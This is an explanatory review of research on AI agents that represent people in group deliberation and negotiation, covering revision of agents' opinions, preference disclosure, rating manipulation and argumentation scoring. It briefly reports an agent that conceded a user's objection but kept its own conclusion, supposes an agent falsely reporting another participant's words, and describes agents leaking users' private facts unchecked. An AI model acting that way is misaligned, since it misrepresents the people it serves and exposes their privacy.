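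Since users are away when their agents act, the platform sends each of them a weekly email. A language model compares the agent's recent actions with the user's memory document, and the action it rates most likely to misrepresent the user becomes the headline, with a link to the page for editing the document. This can catch an opinion that departs from the memory document, but is much less likely to catch one that repeats an error in it, which is the kind of error only the user can spot.

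### Who revised, and what they changed

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. This is hard to interpret, because users who left an opinion unedited may have found it correct, thought it good enough, or never read it. To find out how often the agents misrepresented people, someone would have to show users a random sample of their agents' opinions and ask whether they were accurate.

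Low and colleagues looked for indirect signs by measuring how similar the opinions in a deliberation were. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and equals 1 when the representations point in the same direction.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 766 | 0.745 |
| From a user's own agent, running outside the platform | 107 | 0.747 |
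| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user opened with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". That looks much more like a pattern in the model's writing than the views of 36 people. The averages are weaker evidence because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already hold more unusual views. Varied opinions also aren't necessarily accurate, since an agent could make an opinion distinctive by misstating the user's view.

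Opinions from agents with longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more like the others in the same deliberation (a rank correlation of 0.15). Low and colleagues caution that people with long profiles may be a narrower group, but the result does not support the idea that collecting more text about someone is enough to make an agent represent them better.

The few corrections that users explained are more informative. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which a user told the agent what was wrong with an opinion, about half of them prompted by an email that pointed to risky cases. Users often softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position that the agent had left out. One user complained that they did not know what the text meant. The instructions for writing opinions forbid words such as "however"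 and any presentation of both sides, so some of these users were probably undoing the effects of the instructions rather than correcting what the agent knew about their views.

Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved revision. In one of the other three, a user objected that central planning had failed in the USSR. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

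When a revision goes through, the platform cannot determine whether the agent had misunderstood the user or the user had changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user at that point. The answer matters because a correction should also be applied to everything the agent wrote based on the same mistake, whereas a change of mind need not affect earlier opinions. At present, either kind of revision to the memory affects only future opinions. The user has to find and fix each old one by hand, which takes longer the more active the agent has been.

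Correcting an agent's opinion may not change the result. The Schulze method counts only rankings, and Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which they present as part of the same pattern of agents' positions going unrevised. If the rankings were never revised, users who corrected an opinion changed what their agent had said for them but not how it had voted.

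In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026), Low and Duys wrote that they had designed revision as an afterthought but came to think it was the part they should care about most. They believe people don't check on an agent when the outcome will change nothing. The 1996 Kasbah trial offers some support for this, since people trading real objects changed or deleted their agents 6.5 times each in a day. People whose agents spend their money may well behave more like the Kasbah traders than like Habermolt's users.

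### Correcting how an agent settles a conflict

Habermolt's users can revise only what their own agents contribute, but a participant may also object to how the system weighs people against each other. *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) describes a system that lets groups such as housemates raise such objections. In the reflection stage, the system gathers everyone's schedules and preferences. In the analysis stage, a planning agent drafts a plan, points out the conflicts and explains how it resolved them. In the feedback stage, users can question the explanation, change their preferences or propose a different way of settling a conflict.

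Collecting the preferences reliably was a large part of the problem. Each of the three test scenarios had 60 rules for three people and 12 conflicts between them. A single GPT-4 agent often found only about half of the relevant rules, and in the worst scenario it dealt correctly with about 30 percent of the conflicts. MAP, which used two separate agents for the search, did better in all three scenarios. A user who asks for a fairer compromise may have received a plan that left out one of their preferences, in which case the remedy is to correct the omission.

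Lee and colleagues then had 12 people try the system. Ten thought resolving conflicts was a good job for AI, because they found it draining to do themselves. Seven valued the feedback stage for letting the system adapt. But seven also ran into failures, including missed rules and inconsistent resolutions. One complained that the system sometimes favoured her and sometimes favoured her roommate. Several wanted to see which rules the system had considered and which it had missed.

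The roommate in that complaint was imaginary, though, because each participant worked alone, planning for three hypothetical people. No correction ever met an objection from the person it affected, and handling such objections is the hard part of revising a compromise. Claudia can decide alone how much weight she gives price, but if she tells the system to put price first whenever the friends disagree, she is changing a rule that also binds Tina and Ritchie, and they should have a say. MAP also kept feedback only in the conversation history. Lee and colleagues left adding it to the stored preferences for later versions, so a housemate might have had to repeat a correction in a new conversation.

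### Preferences that move during the bargaining

People also change their minds because of the bargaining itself. In *Dynamic Valuation*, Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004) had people play a student and a financial aid officer who exchanged proposals for a loan. Participants came to think more highly of the proposals they had made or finally accepted. Those playing the officer also came to think less highly of the proposals they received, but those playing the student did not. The pattern changed when participants had rated the proposals beforehand or had talked briefly before the first offer, so the way a system collects preferences may affect how they later change.

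These were people bargaining face to face, but a software agent can have a similar effect. Gimpel's *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* reports a 2005 experiment in which students at the University of Karlsruhe negotiated a tenancy with a program that played the landlord. The program's scripted offers always included a lift for one group of students and never did for another. Two other groups always or never got offers with a balcony. A second landlord then gave everyone the same contract, and the students said how much lower the rent would have to be for them to give up the lift or the balcony.

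| Feature the offers always or never included | Average rent cut wanted for losing it, if always offered | If never offered |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| Balcony | 31.3 | 3.9 |

Gimpel attributes this to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. A feature that appears in every offer begins to feel like part of the deal, so a later offer without it feels like a loss even if it is better overall. The results fit this theory, but they are noisy and come from only 42 usable sessions, split into groups of 7 to 14. Students in the two balcony groups differed by 13.3 points in how much they valued the lift, although the script had not manipulated the lift for them. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the 8-point difference between the lift groups.

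The effect gives the other side's agent some influence over what a participant wants. Gimpel suggests that software could recommend offers designed to keep the other party from growing attached to anything. A participant's own agent could have a similar influence. Claudia might grow fond of holiday A because her agent keeps proposing it, or revise her weights after it falsely reports what Tina said.

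Shifting preferences may also be why so many people using Inspire did not improve their deals. According to an analysis of Inspire data that Gimpel cites, negotiators acted against the preferences they had first stated in about a quarter of cases. Some of them may have changed their minds, but as Gimpel notes, the method of collecting preferences may also have been at fault, so other profiles may have been wrong from the start. His advice to ask people again at the end of the bargaining is sound in either case.

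### Whether a revision should wait

If an offer can sway a participant for a while, there is a case for delaying revisions before they take effect. The case is strongest when the revision would let the agent do something it cannot undo, and when it closely follows an offer or message that may have prompted it. In the earlier bicycle example, the seller's agent may close a deal alone at $200 and must never go below $150. After an evening of low bids, the seller changes both numbers to $120 while a bid of $125 is waiting. The agent could then sell the bicycle within seconds, but a pause until morning would give the seller time to reconsider.

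A pause would do harm if the seller were raising her threshold instead of lowering it. Suppose she learns what the bicycle is worth and raises the threshold from $200 to $250. If the old threshold stays in force overnight, the agent can sell at $210 against her present wishes. So a revision that narrows what the agent may do should take effect immediately, and a pause should be considered only for one that widens it.

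Even then, there are good arguments against a pause. It assumes that the earlier preference is more reliable, but people often state that preference before they know what is available. If the revision is a correction, a pause prolongs the error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), several participants changed their goals after seeing an agent's partial or finished work, for instance by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu. They were better informed by then, and a delay would only have held them up. One participant who tried MAP said that first preferences are "never set in stone" and that a system that can't change with her is not much help.

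It is also unclear how long a pause would have to be. Gimpel recommends waiting a considerable time before proposing improvements if the change in preferences is temporary, but he measured the change only once, right after the bargaining. The research he cites on the endowment effect found that people stay attached to things they no longer own, so waiting overnight may not be enough. During the wait, the buyer may find another bicycle. Few of Habermolt's users revise anything, and a waiting period could discourage some of those who do.

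Zhai and colleagues want users to be able to revise instructions at any moment without stopping the agent. This can be done while keeping most of the benefits of a pause. The agent can start using the seller's new numbers right away to search and draft replies, and hold back only an acceptance that the old numbers would have ruled out. If she has to approve every sale anyway, that step already gives her the time a pause would.

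## Letting participants see one another's preferences

People also revise their preferences when they learn what others want. When Claudia fills in the Travel Decision Forum's form, she can see the ratings Tina and Ritchie have already entered. She may move her ratings towards theirs or away from them before the mediator proposes anything.

### What a group gains from disclosure

The most obvious benefit of seeing another participant's preferences is saved effort. Plua and Jameson, in *Collaborative Preference Elicitation in a Group Travel Recommender System*, illustrate an earlier version of the form with a couple, Björn and Kerstin. Björn loads Kerstin's ratings of hotel services as a starting point. He drops the laundry service and adds a balcony, but keeps her strong wish for a television because her note reminds him that the Tour de France will be on during their holiday. He can also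 link his ratings to hers, so that any change she makes later goes into his profile too. Linking saves the most work, but it lets Kerstin change Björn's profile without his noticing.

Disclosure also helps people whose wishes depend on someone else's, such as the traveller who wants a tennis court only if a friend will play. It can help participants find trades as well. Suppose Claudia wants the mountains in June and Tina wants the sea in September. Claudia puts a weight of 0.8 on the place and 0.2 on the date, and Tina does the reverse. If they compromise on both issues and choose a lake in late July, each gets a utility of about 0.5. If Claudia picks the place and Tina picks the date, each gets 0.8. They are much more likely to find that deal if they know each other's weights.

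How much privacy participants lose depends on what the profile contains. Jameson reports that more than 90 percent of surveyed users of PolyLens, a film recommender for groups, did not mind other members seeing their predicted ratings. But film ratings are fairly harmless. In one of Jameson's examples, a note beside a rating explains that the person can't go hiking because of an injury, which some people would rather not tell the whole group.

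### Agreement that comes too early

The Forum's designers showed 22 technically oriented students a screenshot of the form and asked them to rate hotel facilities twice, once alone and once while seeing another group member's ratings. Fourteen said they preferred to see the other person's ratings, five were indifferent, and three preferred not to because they did not want to be biased or distracted. When the students could see the other person's ratings, they tended to move their own closer to them, and their comments suggested that they wanted to avoid pointless disagreements.

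This is weak evidence about real groups. The other group member was hypothetical, nobody was going on holiday, and the screenshot left out the written reasons. The study also measured what students liked, which may differ from what helps a group decide well.

Stettinger, Felfernig and colleagues (2015), in *Counteracting Anchoring Effects in Group Decision Making*, tested how seeing one another's ratings affects a group's decision. They had 229 computer science students, in 45 teams, choose five of ten extra features for an online game the teams had to build. The teams used a website called Choicla, which revealed members' ratings after one, two, three or all of them had finished, depending on the team. Ratings were more alike the earlier they were revealed. Average satisfaction with the decision was 2.87 out of 5 when ratings were revealed after the first member finished, and 3.73 when they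 were revealed after everyone finished. Teams that saw the ratings later also wrote more comments to each other.

Similar ratings do not prove that people gave in to the first opinion, since they might have learned something from a teammate's rating. But *Biases in Group Decisions* (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier psychological research that also suggests showing preferences early can be harmful. Groups that see preferences early look for information that confirms them and talk mostly about what everyone already knows, while groups that see them later exchange more information and tend to decide better.

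Requiring teams to explain the final decision in writing also raised their satisfaction, regardless of when the ratings were disclosed. Teams with this requirement and the earliest disclosure averaged 3.67, compared with 3.22 for teams with the latest disclosure and no requirement. The size of that gap is uncertain, because these averages are consistent with the overall averages only if relatively few members of the explaining teams answered the questionnaire.

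The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Choosing features for a game depends on facts about effort and risk that one member may know and the others may not, so early agreement can keep the group from hearing useful information. Whether Claudia likes saunas is mostly a matter of taste. If she is nearly indifferent, she gives up little by moving her rating towards Tina's, and a deal becomes easier.

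### Gaming the average

Seeing other people's ratings also makes it easier to exaggerate one's own. An early version of MusicFX, the gym music system, removed any genre that somebody present "hated", and some users changed the channel by saying they hated whatever was playing.

Averaging encourages a subtler version of this. Suppose the friends rate the sauna from 1 to 5, and their true ratings are 3 for Claudia, 4 for Tina and 5 for Ritchie. The mean and the median (the middle rating) are both 4.

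| Claudia's rating | Tina's | Ritchie's | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 (false) | 4 | 5 | 3.33 | 4 |

By reporting 1, Claudia pulls the mean towards what she wants. The mean would be 3.33, which the Forum rounds to a joint rating of 3. A false rating of 2 would not be enough, because the mean would be 3.67 and round back up to 4. Claudia can work this out only because she can see the other two ratings, and Jameson and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can encourage this kind of manipulation.

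Tina can do the same. If she answers with a 5, the mean returns to 3.67 and the joint rating to 4. No one can now gain by changing a rating, and the sauna gets the same score as when everyone was honest. But two of the ratings on the form are false, and anyone who reads it will think Claudia hates saunas.

When the median decides the result, neither woman can gain by exaggerating. If Claudia reports anything below 4, the median stays at 4, and if she reports 5, it moves further from her true rating. This holds as long as preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has one favourite point on the scale and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which voting rules, including the median, ensure that nobody can gain by misstating such preferences.

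Not every preference has that shape. Someone might want a full spa or none at all, because a small one would raise the price and be no use to her. If she rates the spa 5 while the others rate it 3 and 1, the median is 3, her least favourite result. If she falsely rates it 1, the median drops to 1, which she prefers.

The condition also fails when attributes compete, even if each rating is single-peaked by itself. Suppose only two hotels are available, one with a sauna and one with a tennis court, and the software chooses the hotel whose facility has the higher joint rating.

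| Facility | Claudia | Tina | Ritchie | Median | Median if Claudia rates the sauna 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauna | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tennis court | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With honest ratings the group gets the sauna. If Claudia falsely rates it 1, the group gets the tennis court, which she likes better. Using the median discourages lying about each rating taken separately, but Claudia cares about which hotel the group chooses. This matters in the Forum because the friends agree on ratings before choosing a hotel. They also have more chances to bluff because they can keep changing their ratings and rejecting proposals.

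Few of the 22 students were inclined to misstate their ratings, and they did not suspect their friends of doing so. Most said they would worry about misstated ratings in a group with less trust.

### Rules designed by computer

The median ignores how strongly the people on either side of it feel, so a better rule might exist. The Forum could also have a computer design one. For every possible combination of ratings, a program chooses the probability of each joint rating to maximize expected utility while ensuring that no member can gain by lying.

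Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer examined such rules in *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms*. One rule for two people gave a result of 4 when their ratings were 4 and 5, but a result of 5 when they swapped ratings. The result matched the first person's rating both times, and nobody could have given the second person a reason for this. Other rules drew the result at random with probabilities such as 0.9594. In informal tests, people found some proposals bizarre, including joint ratings higher or lower than anyone had asked for.

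These oddities arise because the program maximizes only total utility. Suppose two people want 2 and 4, and each loses one point of utility for every step between the result and their own rating. A result of 2, 3 or 4 then lowers their combined utility by two points. Most people would pick 3 as the fair answer, but the program scores all three equally unless the designer adds fairness to the goal. Designers can also require a rule to treat everyone alike, and in the two-person cases where Jameson and colleagues compared rules with and without that requirement, it did not reduce total utility.

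A computed rule, even a fair one, is harder to understand and remember than a median. How much a group loses by choosing the simpler rule depends on its size. For three people and a five-point scale, the median did exactly as well as the best computed rule under two of the three ways of measuring utility. Under the third, which penalises large disappointments most heavily, the average loss was 1.00 for the median and 0.96 for the computed rule. For two people, the median becomes a coin flip between their ratings. On a seven-point scale, the loss under that third measure was 2.23 for the coin flip and 1.50 for the computed rule.

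But averaging came close to the computed rule in the two-person case, with a loss of 1.55 even when one person manipulated it. Three friends therefore have little reason to accept a rule they can't follow, and two people might reasonably take the average and put up with some exaggeration. However, these comparisons allowed for only one manipulator and considered one rating at a time, so they don't account for the competition between saunas and tennis courts.

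People sometimes accept rules that a computer designs. In *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (2022), an AI system designed a rule for sharing revenue among the players of a game, and the rule won a majority vote against one designed by people. The researchers had optimised the AI's rule for people's preferences, whereas the program behind the Forum's rules was not designed to please voters.

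### Holding back from one's own agent

Participants would still have a reason to distort their profiles if the other members could not see them. They might not be open even with their own agents. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) shows why, using a mathematical model of two people who each decide how much to tell their own agent.

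The model makes these assumptions:

- Each person's preference is a single number.
- The agent starts from what a typical person wants. The more its participant tells it, the closer its estimate moves to the truth.
- The group's decision is the average of the two agents' estimates.
- Each person wants to minimise the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, plus the cost of telling the agent things. That cost includes effort and privacy, and it becomes infinite as disclosure approaches 100 percent.

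Suppose Claudia and Tina are planning a ten-day holiday and their agents assume that a typical person wants four days of hiking. Claudia wants seven. With the formulas that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, the agent's estimate is

estimate = s × (what she wants) + (1 − s) × 4

where s is the share she reveals, and revealing it costs −ln(1 − s). Claudia keeps talking until a little more disclosure would cost as much as it gains her. The gain is 3 × (7 − planned days) and the cost is 1/(1 − s).

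If Tina wants only one day, she and Claudia influence the plan equally in opposite directions, so it stays at four days. Claudia's gain stays at 9, and she stops at s = 8/9. If Tina also wants seven days, the plan moves towards seven as they both talk, so the gain shrinks and they stop at s = 2/3.

| Days Tina wants | Share Claudia reveals | Share Tina reveals | Planned days | Planned days with full disclosure |
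|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 81% | 0% | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 67% | 67% | 6 | 7 |

These are *equilibrium* values, meaning that neither woman could do better by changing only what she reveals. In the last row, both want seven days and get six, because each leaves some of the explaining to the other. Both would be better off if each revealed about 76 percent, but then each would be tempted to reveal a little less. In the middle row, Tina reveals nothing and gets a plan slightly closer to what she wants than she would under full disclosure, because Claudia's agent understates what Claudia wants. Poor representation benefits people with typical tastes at the expense of people with unusual ones.

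Chen and colleagues' participants can withhold information but cannot lie. If they could lie, Claudia would have the same reason to exaggerate as she had on the rating form, since the plan is again an average. Kolumbus and Nisan study that case in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021). Their agents learn by repeated play, and each does as well as it can against the others' past play.

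In their example, two firms use agents to decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs a firm 1/2 to make.

| Cost each firm tells its agent | First firm's quantity | Second firm's quantity | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1/2 (true) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| First says 3/8, second says 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
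| Both say 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

If the first firm understates its cost, its agent produces too much. This would reduce the firm's profit if the rival's output stayed the same, but the rival's agent responds by producing less, so the first firm earns more. The agent would not have found this strategy because it only reacts to the rival's past behaviour, whereas the firm's owner can predict how the rival will react. But both owners can reason this way, and when both lie, both earn less than if they had been honest.

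A person bargaining through a language model is in a different position, since the agent may bluff on its own and the parties may never meet again. Even so, the bicycle seller with a true limit of $150 might tell her agent that her limit is $170 to make it bargain harder. Even an agent that represented her profile perfectly would then turn down an offer of $160, which she would have accepted, because it would have no way to detect that the profile was wrong.

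A profile that software infers from behaviour is harder to fake than one people fill in themselves. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models people who disguise their tastes from a regulator that offers them incentives to choose sustainable options. To keep up the disguise, they sometimes have to choose things they like less. By contrast, someone who enters a false number on a form loses nothing until the agent acts on it.

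### When the agent talks to the group

Claudia can see exactly which ratings the Forum shows her friends, but an agent that writes messages in a group chat chooses what to reveal as it goes. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how 450 participants in the United States reacted to such an agent. Each participant supplied real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the chat to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated work meeting or a family discussion about a trip.

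The researchers varied whether the agent could use everything, only what the person had not marked as sensitive, or nothing personal. They also varied its autonomy. Some participants approved every message, some could only watch, and some had to approve a message only when a second model detected sensitive content in it.

People were most concerned about privacy and trusted agents least when the agents had access to everything. Both effects were weaker when agents asked for approval only of risky messages. Compared with people who approved every message, those who approved only the risky ones reported less concern about privacy (by 0.79 points) and more trust (by 0.49). People who could only watch did not differ significantly from those who approved everything. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of approving only risky messages to a stronger feeling of control, even though these participants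 had less control than those who approved every message.

It is less clear whether they also caught more leaks. Among people whose agent had access to everything, 68 percent of those asked only about risky messages recognised that the agent had revealed something sensitive, compared with 62 percent of those who approved every message and 58 percent of those who only watched. With about 50 people in each group, the gap between 68 and 62 percent is about three people.

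The detector also missed 61 disclosures, about one in six. The agent sends missed disclosures without asking anyone, so a participant may feel more in control while the agent still reveals private facts. The people in the chat were simulated too, so nobody faced a real relative afterwards. The result is a good reason to avoid constant approval requests, but it does not show that participants controlled what the agent revealed.

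### Showing part of a profile

A system can let participants choose whether to see one another's preferences. The Forum does this, which suits the three students who did not want to see other people's ratings. The option is less helpful to someone who wants to keep her own ratings private, or to a group in which one eager member looks at the others' ratings first and adjusts her own in response.

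Choicla can avoid that problem by hiding all ratings until everyone has finished. In *Negotiation and Reconciliation of Preferences in a Group Recommender System*, Álvarez Márquez and Ziegler (2018) similarly have members individually choose the features they want as part of group negotiation. Delaying the display looks like the best default for decisions that depend on knowledge spread across the group, although it prevents members from copying each other's ratings to save effort.

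If members can still change their ratings after seeing one another's, the system can show those changes too. In *User Interfaces for Counteracting Decision Manipulation in Group Recommender Systems*, the interface that revealed the most about members' changes was best at discouraging manipulation. It might also discourage honest revisions, which look the same as manipulative ones in a list of edits.

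A system can also give reasons without numbers. Let's Browse listed the aspects of a web page that it expected everyone to like, without revealing who would like the page most. Intrigue, a guide for mixed groups of tourists, would recommend a palace to the parents for its history and add that the visit was short enough for the children. Such remarks contain no figures that a participant could use to bluff. But Intrigue does not seem to have mentioned the drawbacks for each subgroup, so parents could not have learned from its remarks that the children would be bored.

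Ranges reveal a little more. Suppose Claudia, whose true rating for the sauna is 3, learns only that each friend's rating is between 3 and 5. If the real ratings are 4 and 5, a false 1 brings the rounded average down to 3, her true rating. If both are 3, however, the same lie brings it down to 2, and she would have done better to tell the truth. She learns from the range that neither friend objects to a sauna, but not whether exaggerating would help her. A range works less well for a price, because if the bicycle seller's agent announces a range of $150 to $200, the buyer will offer $150.

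## Questioning other participants and their agents

Claudia could know everything the other participants want and still not know why they want it. Suppose Ritchie's agent rejects holiday B because the resort is too far to drive to. If Ritchie gets carsick, a train might solve the problem, but if he has to be home by Friday evening, it probably won't. Claudia has to ask for the reason, and the answer helps her only if it is Ritchie's actual reason.

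### The moves and the duties they create

Researchers who design conversations between software agents often treat them as *dialogue games*, in which rules fix what each side may say and when. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, survey these games. One of them, the Fatio protocol, lets agents make, question, challenge and justify assertions, as McBurney, in *Some Protocols of Peter McBurney*, describes it. These moves, together with one for taking an assertion back, create the following duties:

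| Move | Example | Duty it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | Ritchie's agent states that B is too far to drive to | Ritchie's side must give a reason if someone asks for one |
| Question | Claudia asks why it is too far | Ritchie's side must answer, and Claudia owes nothing |
| Challenge | Claudia disputes the statement and asks for a reason | Ritchie's side must answer, and Claudia must defend her doubt if asked |
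| Justify | Ritchie's agent states that the drive takes nine hours | Ritchie's side must now defend the nine hours too |
| Retract | Ritchie's agent withdraws the objection | Ritchie's side no longer has to defend it |

Fatio's "question" and "challenge" are both demands for a reason, so both are challenges in the broader sense used so far. Fatio's narrower "challenge" makes it harder to hold up a deal by disputing everything.

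The software keeps a public list, called a commitment store, of what each side has to stand by. In *Towards Practical Argumentation Based Dialogues in Multi Agent Systems*, asserting or accepting a claim adds it to the list, a justification adds the facts and rules it relies on, and a question adds nothing. Some dialogue games also require a speaker to retract an earlier claim before asserting its opposite. For example, if Ritchie's agent has said the drive is too long, it must retract that claim before saying the drive is short.

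But a consistent speaker may still be insincere. McBurney and Parsons quote the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who wrote that a speaker's store "need not correspond with his real beliefs". Ritchie's agent can meet every duty in the table by giving consistent reasons, even if none of them is Ritchie's real reason.

How much one side owes the other also depends on the kind of conversation. The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six:

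- seeking information from someone who has it
- inquiring together into something nobody knows
- persuading
- negotiating over something scarce
- deliberating about what to do
- quarrelling

Real conversations mix requests for information, persuasion and bargaining. A buyer may ask whether a bicycle's brakes work, listen to the seller's reasons why it is worth the money, and then haggle. The seller should answer the question about the brakes. She has good reason not to explain why she turned down $160, because an honest answer might reveal that she would accept as little as $150. McBurney and Parsons point out that people sometimes enter a negotiation only to gather information or to delay a deal, so a demand for reasons can be a tactic. Friends deliberating about a holiday can reasonably expect more openness.

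### Facts, preferences, inferences and refusals

Suppose Tina's agent turns down holiday A, explaining that the resort has no pool, that Tina wants to swim every day, and that she would therefore be bored there. Claudia could challenge any of four things:

- **The fact** that there is no pool. The hotel's website can settle this, and if the agent is wrong, it should retract the claim.
- **The preference** for swimming every day. Tina doesn't have to prove that she is right to want this. An explanation may still help, because if she swims for a bad back, a good physiotherapist might do instead. Claudia can also fairly ask whether Tina ever told the agent so.
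- **The inference** that Tina would be bored. She could swim in a nearby lake, so the conclusion may be wrong even if both statements are true.
- **The refusal** itself. Tina may lose the argument about pools and lakes and still say no, because a deal needs her consent. Her reason is useful mainly because it tells her friends what to change.

Software can easily confuse being safe with feeling safe. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that gives physical tests to older people and has to decide whether to repeat a failed test when the patient and the caregiver disagree. One of the patient's possible reasons is not feeling safe doing the tests. If the patient did not report very bad health in a questionnaire, the robot counts that against this reason. But the questionnaire can't show that the patient feels safe, even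 if it shows that the danger is small.

### Adding an argument and recalculating

A challenge changes the outcome only if the software has a rule that links challenges to outcomes. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of arguments for this. Its agents negotiate the requirements for new software, and each represents a goal, such as safety or energy saving, rather than a person. Every proposal, criticism and revised proposal becomes a point in the graph, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first attacks the second.

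The rule for deciding which arguments stand comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if each of its attackers is itself under attack from an argument that stands. In the holiday case, the result changes with every addition:

| Argument added | What it attacks | Arguments that now stand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claudia proposes holiday A | Nothing | 1 |
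| 2. Tina's agent objects that nobody can reach the resort without a car | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Claudia replies that a shuttle bus runs from the station | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 4. Tina's agent replies that the bus doesn't run in winter | 3 | 2 and 4 |

Claudia's remark about the bus makes her proposal acceptable again by defeating the objection to it. But the calculation doesn't check whether there is a bus, so a participant whose argument goes unanswered prevails on that point.

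In ArgRE, a person can delete an attack they consider mistaken or add their own argument. For graphs with fewer than 30 arguments, the program works out the new result in under a second, because it doesn't rerun the negotiation between the language models. This is convenient for an engineer testing the effects of a change. But it would be unfair between people with opposed interests, since the other side's agents get no chance to reply. For example, if Claudia could add the shuttle bus after Tina's agent had finished, holiday A would win.

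ArgRE also handles retraction badly for this purpose. A revised proposal attacks the one it replaces, but the old one stays in the graph. In the main example, a safety agent proposes allowing a self-driving car 500 milliseconds to combine its sensor readings, and an efficiency agent objects that the car has to plan its route within 30 milliseconds. They settle on a fast check within 30 milliseconds and a slower one in the background. Under Dung's rule, the original proposal is also accepted, because later arguments have defeated both the objection to it and the revision that first replaced it. Cheng and colleagues treat it as a record of the original intent and merge it into the final version afterwards. In a sale, the same rule could revive an offer the seller had already replaced, so a negotiating agent needs to be able to remove a retracted argument from the graph.

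If Claudia argues for A over B and Tina for B over A, each argument attacks the other, which creates a loop. The cautious version of the rule accepts neither argument, and ArgRE can flag the gap for a person. A more permissive version accepts one side, based on priority weights that somebody set in advance. When Cheng and colleagues added such loops to their five test projects, the permissive version covered 86.2 percent of the relevant regulations, compared with 78.3 percent for the cautious version. But for Claudia and Tina, the weights would decide whose preference counts more, and neither of them could change that by arguing.

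The evidence that the graphs help people understand decisions is limited. Three raters gave ArgRE's justifications 4.32 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.07 for a version without the graph. They scored only 21 requirements in both versions and did not agree closely. They also compared the full graph with a bare list of requirements, so a higher score for the graph was almost inevitable. On average, the system could reconstruct a complete trail of reasons for only 41 percent of the requirements it accepted. Cheng and colleagues left studying how people edit the graph to future work.

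### Giving reasons different weights

Under Dung's rule, one unanswered objection defeats a proposal, however trivial the objection is. Civit and colleagues' robot instead gives every option and every reason a base score between 0 and 1. Reasons for an option raise its score and reasons against it lower it, by amounts that depend on the scoring rule.

One of the rules their method can use is DF-QuAD. It first combines the supporting reasons into a single strength s, and the attacking reasons into a single strength a:

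s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

An option with base score b, support s and attack a has a final score of b + (1 − b)(s − a) when support is stronger, and b − b(a − s) when attack is stronger.

Suppose holiday A has a base score of 0.5. Its low price supports it with a strength of 0.6, and its lack of a pool attacks it with a strength of 0.4, so its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. Ritchie adds a second attack, the long drive, with a strength of 0.5. The combined attack is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, and the score drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If nobody has argued for or against holiday B, it stays at its base score of 0.5, so Ritchie's objection changes the group's choice from A to B.

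In their examples, Civit and colleagues use another rule, Quadratic Energy. It adds up the supports, subtracts the attacks to get E, and uses E²/(1 + E²) in place of the difference between s and a. The two rules agree about Ritchie's objection but not about every case:

| Reasons for and against A (base score 0.5) | DF-QuAD | Quadratic Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Support 0.6, attack 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
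| Support 0.6, attacks 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Support 0.9, attacks 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.495 |

In the last row, A beats B under the first rule but loses to B under the second. The friends could agree on every reason and weight and still get a different holiday because of a rule that none of them chose.

The robot's decision can change just as easily. In one of Civit and colleagues' examples, the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating failed tests: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people should get a second chance. The patient gives one reason against repeating them, which is a lack of time. With every base score at 0.5, repeating scores 0.60 and not repeating scores 0.40. Then the patient loses balance during a test. The robot adds the risk of a fall as an argument against repeating, and the loss of balance strengthens that argument from 0.5 to 0.6. Repeating now scores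 0.495 and not repeating 0.505, so the robot stops repeating tests.

A participant who relies on questions does poorly under this scoring. The caregiver was ahead at first only because she gave two reasons, and with one reason on each side the options would have tied. A participant therefore gains more by splitting one reason into several than by refuting the other side's reasons. When Civit and colleagues activated all the arguments in the case where the caregiver wants to repeat a test, each reason attached directly to an option changed its score by 0.11 to 0.15, while a reason attached to one of those reasons changed it by about 0.01. The patient could say that time is short because a relative is waiting, and the caregiver's reply that the test takes no extra time changed the result by less than 0.005.

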